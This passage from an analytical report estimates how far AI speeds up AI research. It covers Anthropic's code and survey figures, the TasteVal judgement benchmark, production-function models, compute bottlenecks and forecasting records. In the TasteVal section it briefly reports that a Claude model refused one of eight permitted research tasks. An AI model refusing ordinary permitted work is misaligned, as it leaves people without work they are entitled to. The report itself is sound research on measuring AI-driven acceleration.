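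Companies can also check whether their models are improving faster. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It said AI was automating some components but humans remained involved.

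These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In the interview, "recursive self-improvement" meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that people use the term inconsistently, and that the loosest definitions would cover almost any technology. AI could help with every new model while only slightly speeding up the whole process from first idea to finished model.

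The News International also reports that AI contributed to a faster launch schedule. More frequent launches do not necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can release two small improvements instead of one large one. AI's contribution may have grown between October and November, but "a major factor" is too vague to convert into an estimate of the speed-up. The October finding is better evidence for a forecast because it concerns the whole research process.

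The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to the speed-up. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Google's parent company that AI generated half of Google's new code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that AI agents now do a large amount of the research and development inside leading laboratories. If AI wrote all the code that engineers would otherwise have written, and took just as long, its share of the code would be 100 per cent but the company would move no faster.

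### Code, output and pace at Anthropic

Anthropic has published three figures for 2026 that seem to contradict one another.

| What Anthropic measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June | 8 times as much |
| Output with AI compared with no AI, by staff's own estimate | March | 4 times as much |
| Overall pace of AI progress | April | "Well short of" doubled by AI |

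Engineers merge code when they add it to the company's shared codebase. Anthropic's introduction uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline for the first figure, while its detailed account uses 2024. The 2024 baseline makes more sense, because code per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

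This count can rise without any added research. AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa reports that in METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. The average can also rise if people who rarely write code stop contributing, because Anthropic divides the total by the number of people who contributed code in the previous 12 months. Kwa doubts that this happened on a large scale.

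Some of the additional code is useful but would not have been worth writing by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it gained less than four years' worth of normal engineering.

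The second figure comes from a poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. The poll asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on only because AI made them quick. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat less than fourfold.

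Anthropic's staff may still have gained more than the people in METR's survey. The staff were using Mythos Preview, a new model they had before outsiders did, and METR found that people who used AI more reported larger gains.

The third figure comes from the model's system card, a company document describing a new model's abilities and risks. Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published the method behind the figure. Unlike the other two, it refers to an R&D speed-up.

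All three figures can be true at once. The project in the first section needs five weeks of work and five weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the work four times as fast, as the staff estimated, the work takes 1.25 weeks. The waiting still takes five weeks, so the project takes 6.25 weeks instead of ten, which is an R&D speed-up of 1.6.

If the researcher also produces eight times as much code per week, the project ends up with 50,000 lines. Perhaps 20,000 of those lines do what the original 10,000 did, and the other 30,000 are for tools the researcher builds while waiting. The extra code doesn't shorten the experiments. If the staff overestimated and their work is only 2.5 times as fast, the project takes seven weeks and the speed-up is 1.4.

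Research may be held up by more than the wait for experiments. Anthropic reports that people cannot review code as fast as AI produces it, and that staff have many more ideas than the company can pursue. AI may relieve some of the pressure on reviewers. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

### How well AI chooses experiments

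The same system card says that AI has sped up engineering more than research judgement. Judgement matters for the forecast because researchers who choose better experiments need fewer of them and so use less experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure research judgement separately from coding.

In each of TasteVal's eight tasks, either an AI model or a human expert proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent writes and runs all the code, and is not told whether it is working for a person or a model. The tasks include choosing data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt is limited to five days and 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

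Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them from leading AI companies and universities, and paid them to study the relevant field before they started. At least two experts tried each task, and models are compared with the best human attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The model refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. The model's attempts cost an average of $282 each, while an expert's cost $9,123, including wages.

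Gains of this kind could speed up research considerably. In the ten-week project, running experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would cut the time spent waiting from five weeks to about 2.2. Even if the researcher worked no faster, the project would take about 7.2 weeks, an R&D speed-up of about 1.4. In the first section, doubling the speed of coding gave a speed-up of only 1.05.

However, the result may not carry over to real projects. TasteVal gives the researcher a quick and reliable score for every attempt, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four tasks and retested two older models. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see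 their scores.

The leading models' efficiency has also improved much faster than their final results. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. This can happen because later experiments usually add less than early ones. If an expert's last 20 hours of computing improve the score by only 5 per cent, a model that matches the expert in half the time may finish only slightly ahead.

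The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had a new component either, so the tasks may have been too short for inventions. The strongest experts were better than the models at recognising when an improvement was due to luck. They first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment.

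TasteVal leaves out choosing which problem to study, working with colleagues, and running many experiments at once on large clusters of chips. The experts also could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the test compares AI with people, rather than people who have AI with people who do not. The figure of 2.3 is therefore not a research uplift at any of the three levels.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on work by its own researchers. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier.

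These moments favour the AI because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The trend is therefore more informative than the 64 per cent figure. A researcher who always followed the AI's advice would avoid some mistakes but also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

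Anthropic has also built a test of models' judgement about whole projects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers judged them. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one the researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. The test doesn't measure whether the projects a model picks would succeed.

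### The companies' interest in the answer

AI companies benefit from reporting large productivity gains. Such gains make Anthropic's coding tools more attractive to customers and investors, for example. Anthropic published its code count in June 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was worth almost a trillion dollars, according to Fortune (2026). Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results readily, but warn that they may leave out weak ones.

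A company may prefer a low figure in a safety assessment, because finding a large speed-up might require it to take additional precautions. Kwa describes a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold that Anthropic watches for, and Google's finding of no significant acceleration appears in a report on whether its model is safe. This does not mean that either company has misreported its results, and Anthropic says that its two larger figures are probably too high. But outsiders cannot tell from the headline results alone how either company reached its conclusion.

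### Measures companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences. They recommend using several together because each has different weaknesses. The table lists the six that would help most in forecasting research uplift or checking the quality of faster work.

| Proposed measure | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
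|---|---|---|
| Fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | How fast AI methods are improving | More staff or more experiments also improve methods |
| Staff estimates of AI's benefit, by team | Whether safety teams gain less than capabilities teams | One team may overestimate more than another |
| Researchers' time on each activity | Which tasks AI has taken over, and where people now spend their time | Time spent does not measure results |
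| Computing power used for each activity | How much research AI agents are doing | Agents can use more computing without finding more |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | The share also changes with chip prices and wages |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by amount of human checking | Whether faster work is still reliable | People may not notice every defect |

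The first measure is closest to an R&D speed-up, but it would be difficult to attribute any change in it to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the total number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. A company growing this quickly should make more progress even without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on how much goes to running AI models. They also want to know what share of technical advances comes from AI.

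Surveys could be improved with little effort. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools. It also suggests offering people money to give up AI for a month and actually taking it away from some of them. The chance of losing AI would give people a reason to think harder about what it is worth to them.

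A company could go further by giving each new model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the others. This would create the comparison group that company records lack. But the company would have to hold each team's computing time fixed to avoid the competition between teams described in the first section.

Some of these figures would reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially and perhaps combine them across the industry. An industry average would help show whether AI research is speeding up, but it could hide one company moving much faster than the rest.

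## Models that turn time saved into research progress

AI companies publish how much code their staff write, but rarely how much faster their research advances. Forecasters use production functions to estimate this. They first convert the speed-up on one task into a gain in a researcher's total output, then convert that gain into an increase in the pace of progress, which also depends on experimental compute.

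### From faster coding to researcher uplift

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as reading, planning experiments and meeting colleagues. Suppose also that AI makes coding 8 times faster and doesn't help with the rest.

The simplest assumption is that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. A project that used to take 100 hours still needs 50 hours of other work, but the coding now takes 6.25 hours instead of 50. The total is 56.25 hours, so the researcher uplift is 100/56.25, or 1.78. Because the other 50 hours remain, the uplift cannot exceed 2, however fast coding becomes. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

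Researchers with a fast coding assistant don't usually do the same projects with less coding, though. They write more code and use it to replace some of their other work, for example by building a tool that checks results they used to check by eye. A standard formula called the Cobb-Douglas function allows for this:

output = (code)^b × (other work)^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Under this formula, researchers do best if they keep spending the same share of their time on coding, however fast it becomes. Coding 8 times faster therefore produces 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work. If b is 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

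The Cobb-Douglas function sets no upper limit on uplift. Making coding 100 times faster would give an uplift of 10, and making it a million times faster would give 1,000. This is hard to believe, since no amount of code can replace some work. AlphaFold2 gave biologists protein structures without experiments, but they still had to find out what the proteins do.

A more general formula covers both cases by adding the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more code makes up for less of the other work. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes. At high values, they are like butter and margarine. If g is the task speed-up and researchers divide their time as well as possible, then:

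researcher uplift = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 gives the fixed-proportions uplift of 1.78, and the uplift approaches 2.83 as σ approaches 1. If σ is 2, the uplift is the average of 8 and 1, or 4.5. The same task speed-up can therefore produce very different uplifts, and nobody has directly measured σ for coding and other research work.

### What eight times as much code implies

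In a July 2026 note, Kwa reduced this uncertainty by starting from how much code people produced instead of how fast they coded. Anthropic's staff were merging 8 times as much code as before, and this figure reflects both their speed and how they chose to spend their time.

The table shows why the difference matters. The second column gives the general formula's results for an 8-fold task speed-up, and the other columns give Kwa's results for an 8-fold rise in code. All the columns assume researchers used to spend half their time coding.

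| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster | Task speed-up needed for 8 times as much code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if staff produce 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with a faster assistant spend less time coding. They would produce 8 times as much code only if the assistant made coding at least 23 times faster, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and making coding about 4 times faster is enough to explain the eightfold increase in code. In both cases, the uplift is close to 2.8.

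Fixed proportions can't explain the rise, because researchers who need equal amounts of code and other work can at most double both. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because a value of 0.3 would require coding to be 114 times faster and take up only 3.5 per cent of researchers' time.

The close agreement is partly luck, because it is strongest when code output rises about 7.4-fold and Anthropic's figure is near that. If code had risen 50-fold, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.7 to 13.5.

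The estimate depends much more on the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes half because that is roughly the median answer of people he has asked, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a share of 30 per cent gives an uplift of 1.87 and a share of 70 per cent gives 4.29. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers used to divide their time.

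Kwa also had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines for the same work. The middle estimate from METR's early-2025 trial is 1.83 times as many lines. If that is right, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

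Some of the additional code may also be barely useful, especially if researchers write it because coding has become more fun. That would violate Kwa's assumption that they divide their time to get the most research done. On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the Cobb-Douglas uplift about 1.6.

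That is close to an April 2026 estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast, which he described as a low-confidence guess. An uplift of about 1.5 to 3 therefore seems reasonable for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and the code count alone can't narrow that range much further.

### From researcher uplift to R&D speed-up

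To include experimental compute, Greenblatt uses another Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of R&D = (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both double, the pace doubles. If labour rises 2.83-fold and compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace through labour alone would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are Greenblatt's guesses, and he also considers a labour weight of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used spending data instead, because a company in a competitive market should spend on each input in proportion to its weight. They estimated that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, which leaves a labour weight of about a third.

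| Weight on labour | R&D speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.70 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Spending is better evidence than a guess, but it reflects what companies believe an input is worth, and they may be wrong. A company that can't hire good researchers quickly enough may also spend more on chips than it otherwise would.

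Better algorithms are also only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to larger training runs, which don't speed up when researchers do. An R&D speed-up of 1.77 would then make overall AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of 5.3.

Anthropic puts the threshold higher still, estimating that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. That would be about 40-fold if the observed uplift is the fourfold gain its staff reported. To match this estimate, Greenblatt's model would need a labour weight of about 0.25, which is lower than any he considers plausible. But the staff's answers may not measure uplift as he defines it, so the two estimates are hard to compare.

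An older tool, BITNET, can illustrate the same formula. It seemed to raise output by 17 per cent among life scientists at universities ranked 26 to 50. If that were a gain in labour, with laboratories and equipment unchanged, progress would be about 9 per cent faster (1.17^0.55 ≈ 1.09).

This calculation assumes that laboratory equipment limits biologists exactly as compute limits AI researchers, and that papers are a fair measure of research. It may also count the same bottleneck twice. The 17 per cent gain is in finished papers, so any shortage of equipment had already reduced it. If that is right, no further reduction is needed, and the network's effect on labour alone would have been about 33 per cent. Estimates from past tools are often closer to an R&D speed-up than to the gains AI users report, so forecasters should not compare them directly with those gains.

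### Diminishing returns and self-improvement

A faster pace of research may not last, because discoveries tend to get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern across many industries and products. The density of computer chips has doubled at regular intervals for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing an earlier version of the study, reported that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

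At that rate, a one-off R&D speed-up of 1.77 would offset about 11 years of growing difficulty. In AI, research inputs such as staff and chips have roughly tripled every year, while the efficiency of algorithms has improved at a fairly steady rate. If AI research needs its inputs to triple each year just to maintain its pace, the same speed-up would offset about six months of growing difficulty.

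Better AI can offset this growing difficulty by speeding up research further. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities takes twice as much research as the one before. With the present staff and no help from AI, the next four doublings would take one, two, four and eight years. The table shows how long each would take if every doubling also sped up research.

| Each doubling makes research faster by a factor of | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
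|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

At a factor of 1.5, AI helps a great deal, but progress still slows down. It accelerates only if research gets faster by more than it gets harder.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turned this idea into a condition they could compare with data. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires the product of three elasticities to exceed 1:

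- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, allowing for diminishing returns
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about seven points.

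Each additional point must then raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Seven such gains multiply research effort almost threefold, which is about what the next tripling of efficiency requires. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, tripling efficiency would less than double research effort.

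The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, partly because staff tend to overestimate their gains. It also measures only researcher uplift, while the condition concerns all research effort, including compute. With Greenblatt's weights, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.14-fold, or about 5 per cent per point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If researchers' output doubled over the last four points, each point raised it by 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

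The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If it improves 10-fold while inputs triple, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent estimate. But inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The data are too weak to show whether AI is above or below the threshold.

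Even a real acceleration could be brief. AI may improve some algorithms much more than others, and those it can't improve would then limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns diminished more slowly. This is evidence that running more agents soon stops helping, at least on that task and with those models.

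*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used newer data and reached a less clear-cut result. It separated the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research AI does per unit of computing power. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. Research therefore accelerates only if both the share of tasks and efficiency increase quickly.

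Tadepalli expressed each rate of improvement as a return that must exceed 1 for research to accelerate. His main estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so either return could be below 1. When he drew values for the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

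His estimate for the range of tasks makes the strong assumption that a research task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long the task takes a person. Under the main estimate, each time the length of task AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If some short tasks, such as deciding whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, remain hard for AI, people would remain a bottleneck for longer.

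Tadepalli's result is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues because they address different questions. He asks where past rates of improvement would eventually lead if they continued, while they ask whether AI already adds enough to research to keep progress accelerating. The main uncertainty in his model is how fast efficiency improves, and knowing that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs. But his model leaves out experimental compute, and a shortage of it could prevent an acceleration even if both of his conditions hold.

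### Whether compute is a hard limit

Researchers may make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments, running smaller ones or stopping failing ones early. If so, more AI labour can keep speeding up progress on the same chips. But if new ideas can only be tested with large experiments, compute limits how fast progress can go, no matter how many AI researchers a company runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute substitutes for staff, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper chips by using much more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

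The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute depended on how compute was measured. When it was measured as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, well above the value of 1 that divides substitutes from inputs that limit each other. When it was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such experiments have become more expensive because models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. If the elasticity is zero, a million extra AI researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

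Whitfill and Wu's study is weak evidence for either view. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90 per cent of research and development compute went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, their higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

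Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites one estimate from economists that puts the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in American manufacturing at 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times as fast.

Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that such estimates apply to AI. The estimates typically come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. And as algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments.

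A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the best models matter. Forethought answers that the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have continued to improve. This is a good argument that a shortage of large experiments does not strictly limit progress. It is less persuasive as an argument that compute in general does not limit progress, because total experimental compute grew enormously over the same period.

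Forethought estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosive acceleration, which it defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year without more hardware. In another report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, it adds that training each new generation of models could take months, which would slow the feedback loop even if experiments did not.

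Limited compute can stop an acceleration from sustaining itself even without imposing a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill estimated that doubling research inputs more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, which seems enough for acceleration. But because AI adds only to the labour share of those inputs, which they weight at a third, they have to divide their estimated returns by three. All of them then fall below 1, too low for the acceleration to sustain itself.

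This dispute matters much less for the speed-up AI gives now than for what it might give later. The table uses Greenblatt's weights and holds experimental compute fixed, while varying the elasticity of substitution between labour and that compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | R&D speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | From an uplift of 10 | From unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
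| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 54 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a project like the one in the first section, where researchers work and then wait for experiments to finish. At an uplift of 2.83, the choice between these elasticities changes the estimated speed of research by less than 15 per cent. With unlimited labour, the choice determines whether research roughly doubles in speed or speeds up without limit. Only an elasticity close to zero would change today's estimate much, because extra labour would then add almost nothing.

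We will therefore learn little about where the ceiling is by observing companies at their present uplift. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve algorithms. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough chips to try this at full scale.

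## What uplift to expect in capabilities research and in alignment research

### Whether past tools are a fair guide

Using earlier tools to predict what will delay and limit AI's effect on research is easier to defend than using them to predict how large that effect will be.

Earlier research tools took time to have an effect. In the first year after two universities both had BITNET, their engineers wrote hardly more joint papers than before. AlphaFold2 had a limited effect because biologists who had a protein's structure still had to find out what the protein did. Computer networks like BITNET helped middle-ranked universities more consistently than others. The better comparisons found that journals gained almost no citations from being online, though simple comparisons had suggested they received four times as many.

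These patterns arise because people need time to change how they work, some steps in a project stay slow, and early adopters differ from later ones. These reasons have little to do with the particular technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also compare AI with earlier technologies, though they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

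The earlier tools are a poor guide to the size of AI's effect. BITNET carried messages between scientists, who still did the research themselves, while an AI agent can write the code for an experiment, run it and draft the results. By Amdahl's law, a tool that helps with 5 per cent of a researcher's work can give an uplift of at most 1.05, while one that helps with 60 per cent can give up to 2.5.

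AI is also changing much faster than earlier research tools did. BITNET offered much the same services throughout the 1980s, while code output per engineer at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level to 8 times that level in about half a year. And AI helps build its successor. E-mail may have helped engineers design better networks, but AI already writes most of the code at the company that trains the next model.

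Some measured effects of AI are already larger than those of early computer networks. BITNET's largest credible gain was a 17 per cent increase in papers at one tier of universities. A forecast that assumed the same effect for AI would have put the R&D speed-up at a factor of 1.1 or 1.2, well below the estimates for leading laboratories in 2026. AI's effects may also appear sooner, since arXiv submissions jumped within months of the release of agents that could do long tasks.

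It therefore makes sense to estimate the size of the effect from recent evidence on AI, and to use the evidence on earlier tools to decide how to correct that estimate for selection effects, bottlenecks and uneven gains.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts are another possible guide. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the pilot study mentioned in the first section, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events in general, to estimate the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from 2018 to 2024.

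The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5 per cent. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

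The study is better evidence that informed people disagreed than of what the probability was. The median of the eight experts' answers depends on the middle two, so one changed answer could shift it noticeably. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR suspects that some participants understood the questions differently.

Since then, most forecasts about AI have turned out too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

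The record is more mixed for forecasts made only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most tests. The table compares forecasts from both sources with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
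| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026, by Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026, by Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80 per cent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026, by superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

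AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

These misses are correlated. When AI improves faster than expected, nearly every forecast about it turns out too low, so the record is closer to one large surprise than to dozens of small ones. Todd traces many of his own low forecasts to this cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast values halfway between the old trend and the new one.

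Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has AI automating its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 per cent. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Test scores can therefore rise much faster than expected while the wider effects arrive slowly, as we would expect if there were a bottleneck.

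Forecasting test scores is also different from forecasting research speed, because more computing power and better data raise scores too. The most relevant forecasting error was about research speed itself. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released new forecasts from its model of AI progress, and even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In November the group concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that this had probably happened.

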